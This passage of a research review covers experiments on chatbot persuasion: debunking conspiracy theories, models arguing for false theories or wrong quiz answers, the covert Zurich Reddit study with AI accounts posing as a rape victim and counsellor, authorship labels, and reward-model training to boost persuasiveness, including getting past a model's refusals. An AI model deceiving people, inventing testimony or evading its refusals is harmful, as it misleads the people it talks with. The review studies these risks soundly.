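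Belief fell less among participants who were more attached to their theory. Among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the drop was 5.8 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Belief fell more among people with more trust in institutions and in generative AI. People who believed there was fraud in the 2020 US election lowered their ratings by 10.6 points, so the method worked on politically charged theories too. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later extended the method to centuries-old beliefs.

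These numbers all come from the original article, which *Science* flagged in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors told the journal that corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The September 2026 correction to Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Data from*, includes 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and its summary still describes a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students independently reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy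 theories*.

### Facts or the machine

DebunkBot often began by granting part of what the believer had said. People who think the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. According to *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, a Slovenian version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the chatbot agreed, then added a detail that few people have ready in conversation. It cited the American Institute of Steel Construction for the fact that burning jet fuel can reduce steel's strength by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower.

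A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in sample conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control programme MK Ultra, and the model did not reduce their belief. This group was too small to measure the effect with any precision, but it differed significantly from the effect on false theories.

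Two follow-ups varied the conversation itself. *Just the facts* tested eight versions on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people changed their minds because they see machines as neutral. Some of its 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory and others a different kind of unfounded belief, according to an earlier version of the paper, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*. ScienceUpFirst's summary, which has the same title as the later version, reports that the conversations worked whether people thought the messages came from a human or an AI, so DebunkBot's success doesn't depend on people seeing machines as neutral.

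### Theories about events in the news

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals when it discusses the moon landings, but almost none exist for an event that is a few days old. DebunkBot's creators, this time using Google's Gemini models, tested it on two such events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a preprint about the first event, covers 789 US adults. The two experiments together had 1,514 participants who believed in a conspiracy behind the event.

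New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the three groups. One talked with DebunkBot about their theory for at least five rounds, another read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and citations, and the third chatted about cats and dogs. DebunkBot lowered belief by about seven points compared with the cats-and-dogs chat, roughly half the effect in the earlier studies. It was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet, which implies that the sheet lowered belief by little more than a point.

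Facts alone may not explain this result, since the people who read the sheet also got facts. Unlike the chat, the sheet could not respond to what a particular reader believed. The chat also took several minutes of active attention, and DebunkBot asked people to examine their own reasoning. When investigators had released little information, DebunkBot relied more on warnings against jumping to conclusions and less on evidence. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most.

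Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another man tried to kill him, and the researchers contacted their participants again. Those who had talked with DebunkBot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would be hidden from the public. If 40% of the other participants believed this, about 25% of the DebunkBot group would. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, so it is uncertain whether one conversation protects people against later conspiracy theories.

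### A change that shrank within a week

Other conversations have had much less durable effects. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot on deep canvassing to discuss transgender rights with Americans in November 2024. The researchers randomized 2,877 people, who first answered a questionnaire on their moral values. GPT-4o talked with half of them for about six exchanges and framed its case in terms of the values they cared about most, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. The control group had no conversation. A week later, 1,155 participants answered again.

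The table gives the paper's most heavily adjusted estimates, with 95% intervals. Effects on feelings toward transgender people are in points on a 0–100 scale, and the paper describes the other effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of feelings | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Agreement that transgender people should have equal rights | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
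| Intention to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

After a week, less than half the gain in warmth remained, and the gain in intentions had almost disappeared. The estimated effect on agreement with equal rights didn't shrink, but it was no longer statistically significant because more than half the participants had dropped out.

The immediate gains may also be overstated, because 12.2% of the chatbot group left during the first session, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for dropouts in several ways and got similar results, but such adjustments can only use what the researchers knew about the people who left.

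Comparing these studies can't settle whether facts change minds for longer than appeals to values do, because the studies recruited from different survey companies and lost very different shares of their participants. Costello and colleagues attribute DebunkBot's lasting effect to careful thought about the arguments, known as the central route. Another explanation may be that people rarely have a belief about the moon landings tested in everyday life, while news and friends constantly remind them how they feel about a contested minority. Human canvassers in Miami reduced prejudice for three months, which suggests that the subject alone doesn't rule out a lasting change.

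The effect of facts in a static message can also fade. WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, reports on an experiment with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Some read an AI-written article refuting an election rumour before they read an article promoting it. This lowered confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later.

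### Persuading people to believe conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reversed DebunkBot's task for some participants. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their belief. Another AI model checked the truth of the claims and rated about nine in ten of the theories themselves as false.

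The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale in three of the experiments, and the share of the model's relevant factual claims that were clearly false.

| Model | Change when it argued for | Change when it argued against | False claims for | False claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most of its safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o (814) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
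| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (818) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no significant difference. Compared with participants who heard the case against a theory, those who heard the case for it rated the arguments as stronger and the model as more collaborative. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose significantly more.

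Instructing the model to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk. Some increase remained, since a few false claims got through and well-chosen true facts can mislead too. Newer models may also refuse to promote a theory. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, almost never agreed to do so.

None of these participants were put in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, because earlier control groups had barely changed their ratings. But part of the change could still be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. That effect would apply in both directions, so it casts more doubt on the exact sizes of the changes than on their similarity.

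Afterwards, every participant whom the model had misled learned of the deception and had a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. Correcting participants immediately was responsible, but it means the experiments can't show how long such beliefs last when nobody corrects them.

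### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are an odd way to test how honesty affects persuasion, because almost all of them are false and the side arguing for them must do most of the lying. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which the same persuader had to be honest on some questions and dishonest on others. An earlier version of the paper listed Philipp Schoenegger as first author.

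Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. A fifth of them worked alone, and the rest chatted in real time with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader received secret instructions to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting their assigned answer chosen. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

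| Persuader's goal | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the human's answer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

Many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without help, so these figures don't measure persuasive effects. A better measure of influence is how much more often quiz takers were right when persuaders argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. The gap was 34 percentage points with Claude (88.6% versus 54.3%) and 20 points with human persuaders.

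Claude's lead over human persuaders was three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones, but this doesn't prove that Claude is especially good at deception. Human persuaders got 85.1% of quiz takers to the right answer, so Claude could have beaten them by at most 15 percentage points. It achieved 23% of the possible gain for right answers and 16% for wrong answers.

Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen how unreliable the AI was. They also found that Claude's messages expressed more conviction than the human persuaders' did, which may explain its lead, although they did not randomize its tone. The paid human persuaders were a better benchmark than unpaid volunteers, but they were ordinary online workers with no special skill in persuasion, and the rules banned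 them from looking anything up.

### Whether truth helps the persuader

In the experiments with undecided people, arguing for the truth gave the model no advantage on average when there were no limits on what it could say. It would have had an advantage if people could recognize good evidence. But participants had only a few minutes, and the model could invent sources faster than anyone could check them. Participants may have responded reasonably to the evidence they were given and still ended up further from the truth.

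*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI systems with 13 student debaters in debates about British government policy. Readers rated every AI system as more persuasive than any of the students. When software decided the winners by formal rules, such as whether a debater had to withdraw a claim, the AI systems did much worse and the students were competitive. The study covered only one topic, and a debater can break a rule of argument without saying anything false, but the results suggest that fluent writing can hide a poor argument.

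Costello and colleagues did find some signs of an advantage for truth. In their first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, ratings started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone at 55 would have to reach 95 to rise 40 points, and many people may avoid near-certain answers. A more convincing sign is that debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while promoting a theory had little effect on the posts.

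The successful corrections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the truthful conversation always came second and came with an admission that the model had lied. If people heard the accurate case first and the false one afterwards, the accurate case might still prevail, but belief in the false theory could also partly recover.

True claims had a clearer advantage when people already knew something about the subject. In the quiz, most people rejected wrong answers even when Claude argued for them. People lack that protection on subjects they know little about, which are also the subjects they are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

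The strongest evidence that truth has an advantage comes from conversations in which the AI was told to be accurate. Arguing against conspiracy theories then changed people's beliefs more than twice as much as arguing for them. Truth helps mainly when something stops the other side from lying. Persuaders have a reason to resist such limits, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive in political conversations also tended to make them less accurate.

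## 2025: the covert Reddit experiment, and whether knowing the author matters

Participants in the AI experiments described so far knew they were taking part in research, and most were paid. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were being studied, by posting AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

The forum has almost four million users. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the poster's view, and a poster who reconsiders any part of it awards a delta. The Zurich researchers counted deltas to measure how often an AI comment changed someone's mind, as Tan and colleagues had done for human arguments.

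### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes a largely automatic process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions: generic, personalized or community. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the first two. In the generic condition, they saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community condition, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas wrote replies in the forum's style.

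The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. Each comment then went up after a delay of at least ten minutes, usually about 15.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. The table shows how often the comments earned a delta. The last two columns give the percentage of human commenters with a lower success rate. Regulars had made at least 30 comments in the previous year, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

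| Condition | Earned a delta (95% interval) | Regulars it beat | Experts it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community style | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% (2 to 3) | – | – |

The human rate covers direct replies to the post, and counts a reply as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the exchange that followed.

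The intervals imply about 160 posts in each AI condition, so personalized comments received roughly 29 deltas and generic ones 27. The difference of 1.2 percentage points has an interval from about −7 to 10, too wide to tell whether personal data helped. Imitating the forum's successful commenters seems to have made the comments less persuasive, but that condition also used only GPT-4o, so style may not be the reason.

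### How it became public

The researchers had planned to tell the forum about the experiment after it ended. The forum's moderators announced it on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators reported that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

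A university ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that it could not block publication and that the risks were minimal. Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 AI comments and said that the team had decided not to publish its results. The evidence therefore comes from a short draft that was never peer-reviewed.

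### How much the comparison shows

The researchers randomized posts among three kinds of AI comment, but not between AI and human replies. The human rate of 2.7% is an average over everyone who replied, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. That selection may have helped less than it seems, because Chen and colleagues found that models are poor judges of which replies persuade this forum's posters. The comparison with experts is fairer, and the AI still did very well. The researchers also claimed to have surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", but nearly 2% of the experts had a higher success rate than the best AI condition.

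Dropping deleted posts may have inflated the AI's results, because a poster who stays to discuss a view is probably more likely both to leave the post up and to award a delta. The draft does not specify whether the human rate also leaves out deleted posts. If none of the AI's comments on the 583 dropped posts earned a delta, its overall success rate would fall from 14.6% to 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

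Speed gave the AI another advantage, because the earliest challengers in Tan and colleagues' data were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The Zurich researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, but give no figures. Even a threefold advantage would explain only about half of the generic and personalized versions' more than sixfold lead.

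A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. In an example from the draft, someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta to a commenter who warned of resentment among colleagues. The poster thanked the commenter for raising overlooked factors, which is much weaker than abandoning the proposal. Human commenters also benefit from generous posters, so this looseness affects what the rates mean more than how the AI and human rates compare. Nobody asked the posters about their views again later.

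The invented identities make the result harder to interpret. A comment from an abuse survivor offers testimony as well as an argument, and honest commenters cannot invent testimony. The draft does not mention these identities or report how often they appeared in successful comments, so nobody can tell how much of the AI's lead came from better arguments and how much from false testimony.

Other bots may also have been active on the forum. Users never said they suspected the Zurich accounts, so they could easily have missed others. If persuasive AI wrote some of the "human" comments, the human rate is too high and the draft understates the AI's lead. If bots wrote some of the posts, the deltas they awarded don't show that a person was persuaded. The researchers don't report checking for bots among the commenters or the posters.

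The AI probably did better than the forum's typical commenter, since it stays ahead even under the harshest assumption about deleted posts. The size of its lead is uncertain, and the draft can't show how such comments would affect people who had not asked for a debate.

### ChangeMyView as a laboratory test

OpenAI had already used the forum to test its models without posting there. The moderators said its persuasion research used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, according to Retraction Watch, which also notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit's content. OpenAI published results in its system cards, the capability and safety documents that accompany new models.

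For the system card of o1, a model released in December 2024, OpenAI had models write replies to posts from the forum. Human evaluators rated how persuasive these replies and human-written ones were. Both o1 and the older GPT-4o scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a reply from either had an 80 to 90% chance of rating higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI set its threshold for clearly superhuman performance at the 95th percentile.

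This percentile compares single replies, whereas the Zurich percentiles compare an AI's average with the averages of individual people, so the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's evaluators also judged how persuasive a reply was without having held the view it argued against. The models' training data may also have included some of the original discussions, including the replies that won deltas.

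In April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment came to light, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address the risk in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The framework therefore no longer required a persuasion test like this one before a release.

### Labels that name the author

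The Zurich experiment can't show whether people would have found the same comments less persuasive if they had known who wrote them. The answer matters to legislators because the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, lists conflicting results. In one experiment, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, a label made almost no difference to messages matched to the reader's personality. Most of these studies asked people what they thought of the message or its source, not whether it had changed their opinion.

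In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies: research on geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. The researchers measured opinions before and after participants read the message. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had written it and another that a human policy expert had. The third group saw no label.

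Support rose by 9.74 points on average on a 0–100 scale. The study had no control group without a message, so this figure may include a demand effect, though the comparison between labels should not. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference was significant, and labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

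Most participants believed the label they saw: 94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human label, or 92.0% of the two groups combined. The abstract of the 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues mistakenly gave 94.6% as the combined figure. Among participants who believed their label, the AI label's disadvantage relative to the human label grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human label.

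The comparison with no label is the most relevant to a labelling law, since human writing would presumably stay unlabelled. It rules out the label reducing the message's effect by more than about 18%. But 31% of people who saw no label assumed that AI had written the text, so the label gave only some readers new information. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors, called the model an expert and chosen subjects on which few people have strong opinions. A plain "AI-generated" label on a message about abortion might reduce its effect more.

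### Whether a chatbot seems human

Evidence from conversations is mixed. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that DebunkBot worked even when people thought it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot lowered belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by 13.8 points when people thought it was human and by 7.9 when they knew it was AI, compared with a neutral control conversation. They had expected the chatbot to do better when people knew it was AI, because people might see a machine as neutral and feel less judged by it.

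However, the researchers excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, which left only about 180 in that condition. Sceptical people may be harder to persuade, and the researchers excluded no one on these grounds from the group who knew they were talking to AI. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would shrink the advantage of seeming human from 5.9 points to less than two.

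Participants also rated the partner they knew to be AI as less neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that this explains its weaker effect, but they measured neutrality only after the conversation, so participants may have rated the AI as less neutral because it had persuaded them less. By contrast, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes studies by the psychologist Zakary Tormala in which people were more willing to engage with opposing arguments when AI presented them.

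### Warnings of political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people believed about a model's politics before they talked with it. Each of the 2,144 American participants agreed with at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

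Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see no message, a general warning that AI can be biased, or a light or heavy warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. The light warning attributed the bias to the model's training data. The heavy one added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw one of him with Trump.

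Without a warning, agreement with the false claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16 to 40%) and the light one by 23%. Among people who had strongly held the false belief, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavy warning.

People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. But some may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to resist, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

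There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers selected people who had just agreed with a false claim. Some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again even if nobody had argued with them. If this accounted for 0.30 of the 1.20 points, the heavy warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90 points, or 38% of the real persuasion.

### A Chinese or an American chatbot

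*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether a model's apparent nationality has a similar effect. In April 2026, 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o and argued against the participant's position on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

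Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a 0–100 scale, and the nationality label made no significant difference. Before the debate, people trusted the intentions of the model labelled Chinese less, but not its competence. According to ratings by another model, participants' messages shifted at the same rate in both groups during the debate. Only ten of 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

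This is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears. For opinions, the researchers tested whether any difference was smaller than 0.28 standard deviations, which is about five points, or half the average shift. A 28% loss, as in the bias experiment, would be only about three points. The researchers could therefore have found the two labels equivalent even if the Chinese label had reduced persuasion as much as the heavy political warning did.

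### Knowing the author and knowing whose side it is on

These results are consistent with each other if people care less about who or what is arguing than about whether it is working against them. The best evidence comes from the four groups in the bias experiment. According to the fuller tables in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, the general warning to be wary of the AI reduced persuasion by only 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The warning that the model favoured the other party, which also gave people a political reason to distrust it, reduced persuasion by about ten times as much.

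An "expert AI" label on a message about college athletes gives no such reason. The Chinese label also gave people little reason to think that the company would gain from their opinion of social media. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst suggest that rivalry with China may feel more distant to Americans than rivalry between their own political parties, and that the label could matter more in a debate about trade or Taiwan. The study of COVID-19 beliefs fits this account only if its participants saw AI as less neutral before they talked with it.

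This explanation is still tentative. The experiments differed in subject, format and wording, and the warnings were much longer than the labels. Nobody has compared an author label with a partisan warning on the same message. Suspicion also doesn't always protect people, since warnings about biased writing assistants did not reduce their influence.

The model retained nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect even with the heavy partisan warning. A warning also reduces a model's influence whether or not the model is right. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus among economists, so the people who resisted it most kept their misconceptions.

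On ChangeMyView, an AI label might have made little difference to a comment that relied on argument alone, at least if the poster had no strong feelings about the subject. But a poster might have hesitated to reward an account that was openly breaking the forum's rules, and a label would have shown that the supposed abuse survivor's testimony was false.

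## December 2025: what makes a chatbot more persuasive

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two models with one set of instructions, so they can't show why some chatbots persuade people more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed that question in their study of political conversations, which *Science* published in December 2025. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the personal data it received, and measured how much each change increased persuasion.

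The study consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. Its count of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 individuals who took part. The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues, then gave participants a second conversation, with GPT-4o, on a much wider range of subjects. The second tested training methods. The third compared four leading commercial models of the time. Most of the 707 political statements came from the wider list used later, which balanced left-wing and right-wing positions on subjects from mortgage rates to foreign policy. The researchers randomly assigned the model, the instructions and the personal data separately, so they could estimate the effect of each by averaging over the others.

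### Conversation and static text

In the first experiment, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points on the 0–100 scale, and a conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. In the third experiment, a message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%, although its figures for GPT-4o work out at about 48%. Argyle and colleagues had found no advantage for conversation in smaller experiments that could have detected a gap of 1.5 points, so the advantage probably depends on the subject and the model's instructions.

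A month later, the conversation's advantage over the written message had almost disappeared. The effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. The one-month figure for the message is rough, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, but the conversation's lead shrank by a statistically significant amount. These numbers are in the paper's supplement, while the main text covers only how well the effects of conversations lasted. They cover one model and ten issues, but they suggest that a campaign hoping to change opinions for more than a few weeks might gain little by replacing leaflets with chatbots.

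### Larger models

The researchers measured a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into teaching it to predict text. For the models with published details, this is:

Compute = 6 × parameters × words and word fragments in the training text

Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The compute used to train most commercial models is secret, so the researchers relied on outside estimates.

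Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among ten open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, it added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, it added 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9).

Much of the gain came among the smallest models. The effect rose from 1.2 points with Qwen1.5-0.5B to 5.4 with Qwen1.5-7B, which took 23 times as much compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 217 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-7B, and its effect was only 3.3 points larger. Hackenburg and colleagues kept a constant gain per tenfold increase in compute because a more flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better. But the slowdown resembles the one the same group found with single messages, so a forecast of 1.6 more points from a model with ten times the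 compute of the leading ones may be too high.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Outsiders believe that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training that follows text prediction and shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI has not said that it was trying to make the model more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which change did so.

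### Training a model to persuade

To study post-training directly, the researchers tried two methods of their own. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate conversations that worked:

1. The researchers selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment.
2. The model predicted each word of the persuader's replies from the conversation up to that point.
3. The training software adjusted the model's parameters to make the word that really came next more likely.

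The quantity that training reduces is:

Loss = −Σ log(probability of the actual next word, given the conversation so far)

Reward modelling, as used here, leaves the persuader's parameters alone and adds a second model that chooses among its replies:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
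2. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
3. The reward model gave each candidate a score.
4. The system sent the candidate with the highest score and discarded the rest.

The second experiment tried both methods, separately and together, on a small and a large Llama model. The table shows persuasive effects in points.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
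|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward modelling | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Reward modelling added 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning added 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the persuadee was open to changing their mind, even if the persuader's replies contain little worth copying.

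The 51% increase mentioned in the paper's abstract is the gain for the smaller model. It made a model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build such a persuader and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model that selected the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, which nobody can run on a laptop, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The warning won't fully apply until someone shows that a small reward model works as well.

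Commercial models gained much less from reward modelling. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third, for an average of 0.6. The researchers suggest that this is because these models write more consistent replies. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.9. When the candidates are nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny, so choosing the best one adds little.

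Dalmiere and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning in October 2026. They used static texts and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimization, which shows a model two arguments for the same claim and makes the more successful one more likely relative to the other. Fine-tuning on arguments helped (d = 0.30), but preference optimization added only 0.03.

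The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Training a model on conspiracy websites may make it worse at ordinary argument, so fine-tuning could have repaired damage from that first stage. Nobody in the experiment read texts from the model before that stage, so this can't be checked. The result for preference optimization is also imprecise, because with about 175 readers per group, the interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The 2.3 points from reward modelling equal a d of about 0.08 on a scale with a standard deviation of 30, and the French experiment was far too small to detect that gain. The French experiment's finding of no effect for GPT-4 is also hard to reconcile with the six points that a message by GPT-4o achieved in the British one.

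### Prompts and personal data

Changing a model's instructions is much easier than training it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight prompts. Seven described a strategy, and the basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In the table, effects are averages across the experiments, and claims are statements that a fact-checker could check.

| Prompt | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation in the third experiment |
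|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the persuadee's own values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, then argue | −1.5 | 2.4 |

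The information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. This result counts against the idea that people reject political facts that don't suit their side and that a persuader must appeal to their identity or values instead. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which new information shifted people's attitudes in the same direction whatever they had believed before.

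Stories and listening may still be good strategies for human persuaders. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, and people may doubt that it sympathizes with them. Deep canvassing also uses part of a short conversation to draw out the other person's views, which leaves fewer turns for arguments. GPT-4o rated 1,000 of the conversations, and by its ratings each prompt mostly produced its intended strategy, which suggests that the weaker prompts didn't fail because the models ignored them.

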